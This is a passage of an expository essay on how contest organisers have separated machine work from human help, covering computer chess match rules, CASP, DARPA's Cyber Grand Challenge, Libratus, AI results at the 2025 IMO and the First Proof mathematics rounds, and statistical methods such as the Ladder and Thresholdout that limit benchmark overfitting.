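After each game, the arbiter tried to reproduce the opening on another computer that held the program and book as originally delivered. If he found a discrepancy, the Fritz team had to explain it to his satisfaction, and the team could lose the game for a violation. The authorised additions to the book would cause some differences, but he had entered those himself and could recognise them. He could also compare the book used in one game with those from earlier games. The arbiter had no such dated copies in 1997, when Kasparov questioned the knight sacrifice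 in the last game.

The 2006 contract revealed even more of the book to the opponent. While Fritz was playing stored moves, Kramnik could see its opening-book display on a second screen, which showed every available move in the current position, the results of grandmaster games and Fritz's own weightings. When the program began to calculate for itself, the arbiter confirmed this on the playing machine and shut down the second screen. The display made it difficult to pass off a human suggestion as a stored move. It also gave Kramnik information that no human opponent would provide, which made the match less like an ordinary contest between two prepared players.

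### The operator as part of the machine

The New York rules were the clearest about what people could do during a game. They defined the operator as "a mechanical extension of the computer", with little or no influence on the result beyond a few listed powers. He entered Kasparov's moves, played Junior's replies on the board and pressed the clock. He could not force Junior to move or delay a move it had chosen. If the moves on the board and the screen differed, the one on the screen counted. If the operator played a wrong move and pressed the clock, Kasparov got ten extra minutes, and a second such error in the same game meant forfeiture.

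The operator also could not change the program's parameters during play, except to adjust its internal clock or correct a fault with the arbiter's permission. Before each game, the team had to submit a configuration document listing every setting the operator could control. If the machine failed, the team had to restore it as closely as possible to that configuration. A technical supervisor watched the repair and kept a complete log.

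The team's clock kept running during repairs, which discouraged the team from using a fault as an excuse for a long consultation. If the supervisor wanted an explanation, he had to stop the clock before asking. The arrangement was demanding because it needed an official who understood the repair well enough to record it. The match did not seriously test it. Bushinsky said that Junior never crashed and the team never had to reboot it.

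As written, the ban on adjustments restricted the operator only after the machine's first move. When Kasparov had White, the team could therefore have seen his opening move and changed Junior's settings before it replied. The requirement to submit the configuration before the game would have helped the arbiter notice a change, but the rules should have made that configuration binding from the start of the game.

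Faults did occur in other matches. In game 4 in Bahrain, Deep Fritz stopped working while Kramnik was a pawn ahead. Kohlmeyer recalled that play resumed after 15 minutes with the program running on one processor instead of eight, and that Fritz still drew. The 2006 contract allowed a fallback of this kind. After an obvious failure, the arbiter was to stop the clock for five minutes while the team decided what to do, then restart it. The team could substitute an identical machine or one with only one or two processors. The arbiter had to approve the replacement and could test it, so ChessBase could not use a breakdown to bring in a faster computer.

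People still handled draw offers. Under the 2003 rules, the operator could accept or refuse a draw on the machine's behalf and consult named members of his team, including Alterman. The operator could offer a draw only when Junior's evaluation was close to level or its predicted line repeated moves. Alterman could also consult Junior on another computer, which most people following the match did not know. In the last game, the team declined Kasparov's draw offer, let Junior play a few more moves and then offered a draw, which Kasparov accepted.

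This was legal human influence on the result of a match whose score was level. Kasparov had suggested requiring a draw whenever the program's evaluation fell within a certain range. Bushinsky replied that a fixed range would ignore the complexity of the position and the state of the match. He also thought that leaving the decision to the machine could force a tired player through hours of pointless moves. These are good reasons to give people some discretion, but it would have been better to tell the audience who was exercising it. The 2006 contract narrowed this power by letting the operator offer a draw only after Kramnik had offered one and the operator had declined. Kramnik could also claim a "technical draw", which Fritz's side could resist only by showing progress in the previous ten moves.

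### Logs, copies and replay

The New York operator had to give the arbiter a log after each game, within 30 minutes if possible. The log had to show each stage of the search, the evaluation at that stage and the time spent on every move. The arbiter passed it to a committee of experts acceptable to both sides. According to Bushinsky, the experts also watched the program's evaluations and use of time on a monitor during play.

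The operator also had to hand over a copy of the program within 30 minutes of the end of the game. The arbiter kept the copy confidential, but if someone questioned a move, match officials could give the program the same position and see whether it chose the same move.

The arrangement still relied on the developer to supply the copy after the game. A dishonest team could have submitted a different program, although that program would have had to reproduce the recorded calculations. The evidence would have been stronger if the arbiter had taken the copy from the playing machine. The 2006 rules came closer to this, since the arbiter held the final version from October and Kramnik's team could copy the version in use under the arbiter's supervision.

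Replaying a program's moves exactly can also require knowing the size of its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already examined. The 2006 rules noted that this size could slightly affect the program's choice of moves. ChessBase could withhold the size from Kramnik but had to disclose it to the arbiter so that he could reproduce Fritz's calculations. A single different move on replay would therefore have needed investigation before anyone treated it as proof of cheating.

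The Bahrain match had relied on a simpler test, in which the arbiter was to give Fritz a set of positions and compare its answers with those from before the match. The team had to explain any discrepancy to him and to Kramnik's side. Such a test takes little effort and does not require access to the source code, but it can detect only changes that alter the program's answers to the chosen positions. Outsiders could also examine the program after the match. ChessBase's *Did Kramnik really play against the world's strongest program?* (2002) reported that the Swedish chess computer association had tested the Bahrain version and rated it 21 points above the previous leader on equal hardware. The rating was useful evidence of the program's strength, but it could not show who had chosen a particular move in Bahrain.

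The contracts also differed on who could see the records. In New York, the committee was to review and release a log of what people did to the machine, such as correcting its clock. Junior's calculations stayed with the arbiter and the committee. This protected the team's trade secrets and prevented Kasparov from learning between games how the program judged its positions. But the secrecy caused an argument over game 4. Someone in Kasparov's camp accused Junior's team of torturing Kasparov by playing on in a clear draw. Bushinsky answered that Junior's evaluation had been very positive, which the committee could see but Kasparov's camp could not.

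After each game in 2006, by contrast, ChessBase had to give both the arbiter and Kramnik's team a printout that included Fritz's evaluations, search depth, expected moves and thinking time. Kramnik could therefore check a suspicious decision without waiting for an official's verdict, and could also use the printout to prepare for the next game.

### The advantage to the human player

Critics thought these protections went too far. The Mail & Guardian described the Bahrain rules as "stacked heavily in Kramnik's favour". Kramnik could practise against the final program on the match hardware. He could also adjourn a game after move 56 and analyse the position overnight with Fritz itself, which in effect let him see how the program would continue. The 2006 contract included the same adjournment right.

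Kasparov's website had raised a related concern in 2001, that Kramnik and his assistants might find hundreds of ways to beat the program at home and then repeat eight of them in the match. The organisers replied that this might work once, but ChessBase could switch to another line in its book for the next game. They did not freeze the book completely for this reason, since a match against a program that had to repeat the same choices would have tested Kramnik's memory more than his chess.

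The results partly support the critics. The advance copy gave the human player a real advantage, but a stronger program could overcome it. After Kramnik's second win in Bahrain, the commentator Danny King said Kramnik had "brainwashed" Fritz with his preparation. Bushinsky thought his own team had underestimated what Kasparov could learn even from a six-month-old Junior, especially about its openings. But Kramnik said he had not prepared most of the openings played in 2002, and he did not win that match. In 2006 he received the final version in advance, could see Fritz's opening book during play and got a printout after every game, yet he lost by two points.

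Fairness is another argument for giving the human player a copy of the program, since the developer can study a champion's published games. But a copy also lets the player test as many positions as they like, which an archive of games does not allow. The New York contract gave Kasparov an older copy, a reasonable compromise for a match against a team that could keep working on its program. For a test of a fixed program, the final version was more appropriate, and the developer had to accept that known weaknesses would remain.

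Arguments about fairness continued after 1997, but their subject changed. The published accounts of these three matches describe quarrels over advance copies, draw offers and the selection of Fritz as Kramnik's opponent. None reports an accusation that a hidden grandmaster was choosing the machine's moves. This is only modest evidence that the rules worked, because many of the accounts come from ChessBase, which had a commercial interest in Fritz's reputation.

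Shortly before the Bonn match, Kramnik himself was suspected of getting help from a computer. The team of Veselin Topalov, his opponent in a world title match, claimed that his moves agreed suspiciously often with those of Fritz 9. *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* repeated the comparison and recorded the program's settings and results. It preliminarily concluded that the high rates of agreement were explainable and provided no decisive statistical evidence of cheating. It also criticised Topalov's team for publishing no data, logs or method. Kramnik had no log of his calculations to give an arbiter, so investigators had to work from his moves alone.

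## Contests that separate machine work from human help

An arbiter at a chess match can sit beside the machine, and the New York rules of 2003 limited its operator to little more than manual tasks. Organisers of other contests can often observe less of the work. It may take weeks on computers they never see, or end in a mathematical proof that reads the same whether a person or a machine thought of it. To establish that the machine did the work, organisers have relied on short deadlines, sealed computers and entrants' own accounts. In 2026 a group of mathematicians began running the entrants' systems themselves.

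### Servers and human groups in CASP

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply proteins whose shapes they have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Entrants see only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain, and may submit up to five predictions per protein.

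Entrants take part as servers or as "human" groups. A server is a program that receives the sequence over the internet and returns a prediction automatically, normally within three days. A human group has about three weeks and may combine any software with its own judgement. It may also start from the servers' predictions, which the organisers release after the servers' deadline. Before its 14th round, in 2020, CASP scheduled a "dry run" to test the connections to the servers. The short deadline discourages hidden expert work but cannot rule it out, because a server runs on its developers' own computers.

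DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its program AlphaFold in the human category that year and won by a wide margin. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that one researcher at a time, on a weekly rota, ran the system and checked each prediction for warning signs, such as low confidence on the program's own measure. The team submitted almost all the predictions without manual work but intervened on a few, which made a substantial difference on three targets.

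One protein was a transporter, which moves substances across a cell membrane and can face inwards or outwards. AlphaFold's five predictions all had nearly the same shape. The team removed most of the related sequences the program normally uses, which made it follow known structures facing the other way. They submitted three predictions made this way and two of the originals. One of the three matched the measured structure better than any other entry in the contest.

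Another target was a chain of 2,180 amino acids, parts of which looked nearly unfolded in the prediction. The team predicted sections of the chain separately and fed some of the results back to the program as templates for the whole. The third was a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The protein had few known relatives for comparison, so the team searched more databases, built an experimental variant of AlphaFold and ran it repeatedly.

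CASP's usual accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. According to Jumper and colleagues, the manual work raised AlphaFold's average by 1.14 points, to 88.01. In the assessors' ranking, which adds up how far each group scored above the average on each target, AlphaFold scored 244.0 and the next group 90.8. Human help therefore cannot explain the victory, although it made a large difference on particular proteins. On one section of the long chain, AlphaFold scored 16.6 when it worked on that section alone and 83.3 with human help.

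DeepMind also changed the program during the contest. It retrained AlphaFold on longer stretches of protein to fix the fault with long chains, and used the new version for several later targets. When the team reran every target on the final automatic system, the manual work turned out to have added only 0.01 points. This is good evidence that the program no longer needed the help. But the rerun included the proteins on which the team had discovered the faults, so it is weaker evidence of how well the fixes would work on new proteins.

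CASP's "human" label indicated that people might have helped, but not how much. Only DeepMind could supply that information, and it did so in a usefully detailed paper a year later. An entrant that wanted to exaggerate its program's independence could have written a vaguer one.

### The sealed machines of 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead removed the opportunity for people to help. Its Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking tournament for programs. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) contrasts it with the human contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system" that had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, write repairs and install them on a network, all without human help. In the qualifying round of June 2015, 28 teams' systems had 24 hours to work through 131 programs.

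Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* calls the first all-machine hacking tournament. Their systems ran on computers that DARPA supplied, with an air gap separating them from outside networks. Communications of the ACM reports that the only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. The teams therefore could not send advice to their systems during the 96 rounds. The U.S. Department of War counted 15 supercomputers on the stage and eight referees monitoring the software's output.

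Mayhem, the system that eventually won, malfunctioned partway through the final, and its builders could not intervene because the machines were isolated. In a commercial product, a fault like this would need a quick repair. But DARPA was testing whether machines could defend a network alone, so a machine that needed human help had partly failed.

The air gap gave much stronger evidence than CASP's deadline because nobody had to trust the entrants' accounts of the day. But it covered only the day of the contest. People had spent years putting their knowledge of hacking into the programs, and the contest counted that as legitimate design. DARPA could fully separate the machines from human help that day because each team's entire system fitted on a stage. To isolate a commercial language model in the same way, an organiser would have to persuade the company to hand over the weights.

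### A poker program that repaired itself

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, was designed to change between sessions. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

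Before the match, Libratus had computed a strategy for a simplified game with a short list of bet sizes. If a professional bet some other amount early in a hand, the program treated it as a nearby amount on the list. This approximation created weaknesses, and the professionals compared notes in the evenings to find them. Overnight, a module that its designers called the self-improver picked out amounts that the professionals had bet often and that were far from any on the list. It computed responses to some of these on a supercomputer and added them to the strategy for the following days. The program used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy and did not try to model how they played.

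For the professionals, this resembled Kasparov's experience in 1997, since a weakness they found one day could be gone the next. But Deep Blue's engineers chose what to repair, whereas Brown and Sandholm had written a procedure that selected the repairs automatically. This self-improver was part of the system under test, so its nightly work was not a developer's intervention. That difference determines whether a match can show that a machine beats professionals without human help.

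Whether the machine or a human made a repair matters much less to someone who wants to know how the present version behaves, because either kind of repair puts earlier results out of date. Freezing a system like Libratus completely would disable its ability to update its strategy, so a sensible freeze would keep the updating procedure constant and let the strategy change. Evaluators would then need to log a copy of the strategy at the start of each session.

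Such copies would also help to show whether a repair was automatic or entered by an engineer, which players at the poker table cannot tell. An evaluator who had the first evening's strategy, the day's hands and the random numbers the program used could repeat the night's computation and compare the results. For Libratus, this would have required a supercomputer, as the original computation did.

### Gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad

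The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental language models had scored 35 of the 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. Both companies said that their systems had kept to the students' time limits and written their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists the gold-medal score among the company's milestones.

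The IMO's own coordinators graded Google's solutions, and the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. Both companies published their proofs, so any competent mathematician could check the marks. The difference in grading therefore affected the official status of the scores more than their credibility.

Even for Google, the organisers certified only the answers. Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power a company had used and whether people had been involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. He said that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model wrote it. A student's gold medal certifies more than a correct proof because invigilators watch the student write, whereas nobody from the IMO watched the companies' computers.

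Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a former gold medallist, argued that week that a system's ability can vary enormously with the resources and assistance it gets and with the way its makers report the outcome. He asked readers to imagine giving the students in the contest several days for each session, or textbooks and a search engine. The six members of a national team might work together, while their team leader rewrote the questions in a more convenient form and steered them away from unpromising approaches. The leader might submit only the best of their solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough.

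Each student's ability would be the same, yet a team that could not reliably win bronze under normal conditions might regularly win gold. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with students unless somebody other than the competitors had chosen the test conditions. His argument does not imply that either company cheated, and some of his changes would be proper in research, where colleagues share ideas and there is no time limit. But a score obtained with those changes does not measure the same thing as the students' scores.

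### First Proof and "limited human supervision"

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI companies a harder test. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in the group's own research. The mathematicians had already solved them but kept the answers encrypted until the deadline on 13 February. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026), they were frustrated by companies that claimed mathematical results without transparency.

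The organisers asked for proofs that a system had produced autonomously. People were not supposed to contribute mathematical ideas or content, or to help the system isolate the core of a problem. But the entrants ran their own systems, and the organisers did not enforce rules or grade the answers.

OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and it withdrew its initial confidence in a sixth. It described the process as "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

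Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called this input "strictly against the rules". That seems right for the suggested strategies, because knowing which approach is worth another try can be a large part of solving a problem. The requests for clarification are harder to judge. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, point out that referees ask authors such questions all the time, so an answer might still count as autonomous if the full transcript showed that the human had contributed no mathematics. They add that it takes an expert to know which step to question.

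OpenAI did not publish such a transcript with its proofs. It later added an appendix of prompts meant to "simulate" its staff's manual interactions with the models. These prompts can illustrate the kind of help staff gave, but they are not a record of what staff typed. The model was also still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that it could solve two of the problems at first and at least three more as training went on. The five proofs therefore came from different checkpoints, so the total is not the score of any one version. OpenAI conceded that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

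Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their system, Aletheia, much less help. They copied the questions into it unaltered and passed its output through a checking prompt they had written in advance. They did not interact with it further, even when they did not understand a step. They published the raw prompts and outputs with a "human-AI interaction card", a short diagram of who had contributed what. Most of the experts they consulted judged six of the ten answers correct, although two of the seven who assessed problem 8 disagreed.

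People still influenced the total of six solved problems. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different models, and chose a preferred answer for each problem. By the team's own assessment, one version solved four problems and the other five. The total therefore depended on human experts picking the right answer on the three problems where the versions differed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that selection can confer a "potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's ability, and their table of both versions' results lets readers exclude its effect.

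The team also guarded against the suspicion that Aletheia had seen the official solutions. Google had not yet given permission to publish, so the team emailed its answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. Mohammed Abouzaid, the project's lead author, later confirmed that the answers had existed in time. The email proves when the answers existed, but readers still had to rely on the team's account for the claim that nobody had helped.

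Even the accounts of other entries were unclear. Scientific American reported that several seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and AI systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked of such cases, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The magazine later noted that the companies' internal efforts, which it called "opaque", had vastly outperformed their public models. Better unreleased models, human help or both could explain that gap, but outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed.

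### When the organisers run the machines

For the second round, in May and June 2026, the mathematicians decided to run every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the autonomy of the systems as "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in the new round. Each entry had to solve ten problems in one attempt within 24 hours and keep a log. An entry could be a publicly available model with a prompt, or a harness that called such models. The organisers accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, one of them from a UCLA team that included Tao.

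For each system, the organisers started a new rented computer, copied over the software and the questions, and collected the output when it finished. Entrants had written their instructions before they saw the questions. This gave the contest a workable boundary between design and help, because people could put whatever they liked into the system beforehand but could not add anything afterwards.

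"Near-guaranteed" is a fair description. The organisers controlled the computer that ran the harness, but the harness sent its questions over the internet to models on the companies' own servers. In principle, a company could have recognised the questions and intervened there. But it would have had only 24 hours to do so and produce a convincing record of the model's work, which is far less plausible than a developer typing a hint to its own system.

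The restriction to public models kept Aletheia out of the contest, according to 王 (2026) in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese report on the results. The contest therefore provided no evidence about the strongest unreleased systems, but its results described products that other mathematicians could use.

About thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil from a team led by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, solved six problems. Castelvecchi called the exercise AI's "most scrupulous maths test yet" in Nature.

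The report on the round also discloses irregularities. ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of a technical fault, while ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry of unrecorded length. Princeton's harness, Momus, suffered apparent timeouts that corrupted at least four calls to its model, but the organisers still graded its answers. They also tried to repair minor formatting errors that stopped documents from compiling. These irregularities are small, but a retry is a form of help that readers could not detect from the score alone.

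A third round followed in early October, again with 24 hours for each system and no human input. First Proof (2026) reported nine correct answers for ProofCouncil and seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (a 2026 paper) gives the other scores as four for the harness MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which used a model with downloadable weights. Systems now lost points for wrong answers, and Siege declined to answer five of the problems.

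ProofCouncil used Astra as a base model, along with models from Anthropic and Google, and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Its designers' ideas about how to divide and check mathematical work clearly helped. Because they built those ideas into the software before the test, the extra points should be credited to the system, though not to Astra.

Companies that compete in First Proof also help fund it, a double role similar to IBM's in 1997. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made unrestricted donations. But the organisers do not use the companies' money to pay the editorial board, and they publish far more than IBM did. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the problems, solutions, referees' reports, logs and harnesses' source code, so sceptics can check for favouritism without the organisers' cooperation.

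### A correct proof and its discoverer

In most mathematical research, no organiser runs the machine. A computer can now determine whether a result is correct if someone has written the proof in a formal language. Lean, the most widely used system of this kind, checks that every step follows from the ones before. The check is the same whether a person, an AI model or both found the argument.

A problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows that a proof can be valid while it remains unclear whether AI produced it without human help. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a solution by AI systems with a proof in Lean. For a time people believed that one of the outputs had built on a human's mathematical observation, in which case the solution would not have been autonomous. Kevin Barreto, a participant, then explained that nobody had supplied such an observation. His account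 resolved the doubt about authorship, which had no bearing on the proof's validity.

A fuller record can make such a clarification unnecessary. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a study of a component of language models, describes the human interventions at each stage of the work. People wrote the initial prompt, and the AI agent then found the main theorems without further input. People chose which theorems to keep in the Lean version, checked that the formal statements meant what they intended, and reorganised the code. They also suggested looking for an explicit counterexample and repeatedly asked for smaller ones. It would be accurate to say that the agent found the main theorems autonomously, but misleading to describe the search for counterexamples that way.

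Encouragement is harder to classify. In August 2026 Anthropic described work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, in which an employee's input was mostly messages such as "keep going". These contain no mathematics, but Anthropic thought they had helped its model Claude overcome its initial scepticism about making progress. Willison (2026) quotes firmer prompts from the company's research on breaking ciphers, in which the user refused to let the model change its targets and told it not to look for "low hanging fruit". These prompts didn't tell the model how to attack the ciphers, but deciding which results are worth having is part of a researcher's job. First Proof's later rounds banned further interaction, so even "keep going" would have broken the rules.

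Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a more important result, attributing the core algorithm to an internal research version of Claude that found it on 16 October with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, which refutes the hypothesis.

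Anthropic had the proof formalised in Lean. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. The headline conflates two kinds of checking. Lean verified the logic mechanically, so the theorem does not depend on one copy of Claude approving another's work. The AI reviewers compared the Lean proof with the printed one. If they missed a discrepancy, the printed explanation could be faulty even though the formal theorem was true.

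People can check what a formal theorem states without following its whole proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did this for the refutation that OpenAI released at the same time. He found that its Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result. The bound was weaker than in the printed theorem but still subexponential, which is enough for a refutation. Other researchers are already building on Anthropic's version. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) takes both refutations as established and studies how large a problem must be before the new method has an advantage.

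Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". These labels describe who wrote the text and how much of it people have understood, but not who made the discovery. The statement about the core algorithm does cover the discovery, and it is clearer than OpenAI's February phrase "limited human supervision" because it names a stage of the work and rules out any human contribution to that stage.

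The claim of autonomy is still harder for outsiders to check than the Lean proof. Anyone with a copy of Lean can verify the theorem, but the model that found it is internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot repeat the discovery. To assess the claim as First Proof's readers can, they would need the prompts, the number of attempts and the log of the successful run. Those records would also show how reliably the model solved the problem without human input. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may have worked as autonomously as one that succeeds on its first, but it is far less reliable.

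## Repeated submissions and overfitted test sets

The second round of First Proof gave each entry one attempt. Many AI benchmarks allow more, which lets a developer distort its score without touching the system during any run. The developer can submit a version, read the score, change something and submit again. Each version stays fixed while it answers the questions, so freezing the system and keeping a complete log of the last run would not reveal the distortion. Readers of the final score may never hear about the earlier runs that caused it. Even if the developer learns nothing from those runs, it can gain by reporting only the luckiest one.

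### The luckiest of twenty

Suppose that a benchmark consists of 1,000 questions taken at random from a much larger stock, and that a system would answer 80% of the whole stock correctly. Its score on the benchmark depends partly on which questions happened to come up. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

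A developer now submits 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 1.26 percentage points, that is about 2.4 points, so the developer can expect to report about 82.4%, although no version is better than any other. On fresh questions, the winning version would average 80%.

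The excess grows slowly with the number of entries and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

| Equally good entries | 1,000 questions, independent errors | 1,000 questions, overlapping errors | 10,000 questions, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

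Changing how scores are calculated cannot eliminate the problem. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proved that with k entries and n test questions, no method can guarantee an error in the best score smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all its entries before seeing any score.

The column for overlapping errors is more realistic, because all 20 versions answer the same 1,000 questions and versions of one model tend to fail on the same ones. If the set is easy for that model, all the scores rise together. Picking the top score inflates the result only through luck that differs between versions. If the correlation between any two versions' results is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two versions with 80% accuracy and independent errors would disagree, one right and one wrong, on 32% of the questions. If they disagree on only 8%, ρ is 0.75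 and the excess halves to 1.2 points. The luck they share still affects the reported score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Blum and Hardt recommend comparing such entries question by question (a paired test), which is much more sensitive when the entries miss many of the same questions. In the example, this reduces the standard error of the difference between two versions from 1.8 points to 0.9. But it also halves the lead that the best of 20 entries gains by luck over an equally good rival that entered once. Without a correction for the other 19 entries, a paired test would therefore make luck look like progress just as often as an unpaired one.

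Submitting several versions is still sensible engineering. If some are truly better, the top scorer is probably one of them, and only that version needs retesting on new questions. Selecting the best result can also make failure rates look too low, which matters for safety tests. If 20 settings of a filter each let through 9% of harmful requests, and each is tested on 200 such requests, the best result would show a failure rate of between 5 and 6% on average, assuming independent errors.

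### When each entry learns from the last

A developer can gain more if it uses each score to decide what to submit next. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how this happens in ordinary contests, even without anyone intending to cheat. A team refines its current approach if its score rises and tries a different one if its score falls. The model then depends partly on the particular questions in the test set, so the usual formula for the standard error no longer applies. The team's score may keep rising while its model gets no better at new questions, which is called adaptive overfitting.

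Adapting each version to earlier test scores is harder to correct for than picking the best of a fixed set. A team that fixes 20 versions in advance has 20 chances of a lucky result. If the team adapts instead, a different first score would have led to a different second version, and so on at every step. The number of versions it could have built multiplies each time, so correcting for the 20 it submitted isn't enough.

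*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, demonstrates the danger by simulating an analyst who tries to predict a label from 10,000 measurements. The measurements were all random noise, so no method could be right more than half the time. The analyst had 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 held out for testing. She looked for measurements that seemed related to the label, kept those that showed the same relationship in the held-out cases, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. When she tested it on the same held-out cases, its measured accuracy was more than 63%.

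A contestant can also learn about hidden answers from scores alone, without reading the questions. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers, in which a contestant submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. Each kept sheet matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 400 random sheets and 4,000 questions, a rough calculation gives the final sheet a score of about 57%, compared with a little over 52% for the best single sheet. In general, with k random sheets and n questions, the final sheet's margin above 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than the √(log k / n) from picking the best single sheet.

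Contamination, which means training a model on the test questions, is a different problem from adaptive overfitting and can have a far larger effect. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a deliberately "cheating" version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that scored 96.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The best model on the paper's comparison leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. A held-out test set guards against contamination, but adaptive overfitting can still occur as long as the developer sees scores.

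### Rationing the feedback

An organiser could limit the number of submissions, or require developers to specify all their experiments in advance. Hardt thinks such restrictions clash with the way data scientists work, and two methods from 2015 instead limit how much each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout, an example of a "reusable holdout". It works as follows:

1. The organiser splits the data at random into a training set, which the developer may use freely, and a held-out set, which only the algorithm can read.
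2. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the algorithm returns the training figure. The developer learns only that the held-out figure is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out figure with a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget.
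5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also varies the threshold slightly at random, so that a developer can't find the exact held-out figure by probing around it. With this randomness, changing any one held-out case would barely alter the chance of any particular answer. This property, called differential privacy, comes from research on protecting personal data, and here it prevents the developer from tailoring a model to individual cases.

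Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the model's true accuracy until the budget runs out, however the developer chooses its models. The number of models the developer may check can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that fit the training set much better than new cases can grow at most roughly with the square of that size. In the experiment with random noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, though with settings that the proof doesn't cover.

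Thresholdout suits a contest in which the organiser supplies both the training set and the holdout set. It is harder to apply to a general language model, because the developer trains it on a mixture of text that looks nothing like the evaluator's secret questions. The evaluator would first have to release a practice set that resembles those questions, which could be dangerous if they are about weapons.

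Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs no training set. It gives up on reporting every entry's score and tracks only the best so far:

1. The algorithm scores a new entry on the hidden questions without publishing the result.
2. If the entry beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, such as one point, the algorithm publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. This becomes the score to beat.
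3. Otherwise, the algorithm shows the old best score again.

A developer who tries 20 minor changes will therefore usually see the same score 20 times, and cannot tell which changes helped slightly. With one-point steps, the score can improve only about 100 times between 0 and 100, which limits how much the hidden questions can influence the developer's choices. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k entries and n test questions, the error in the best score is with high probability at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, whatever the contestant's strategy. A thousand times as many entries would raise this limit only a little. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of entries.

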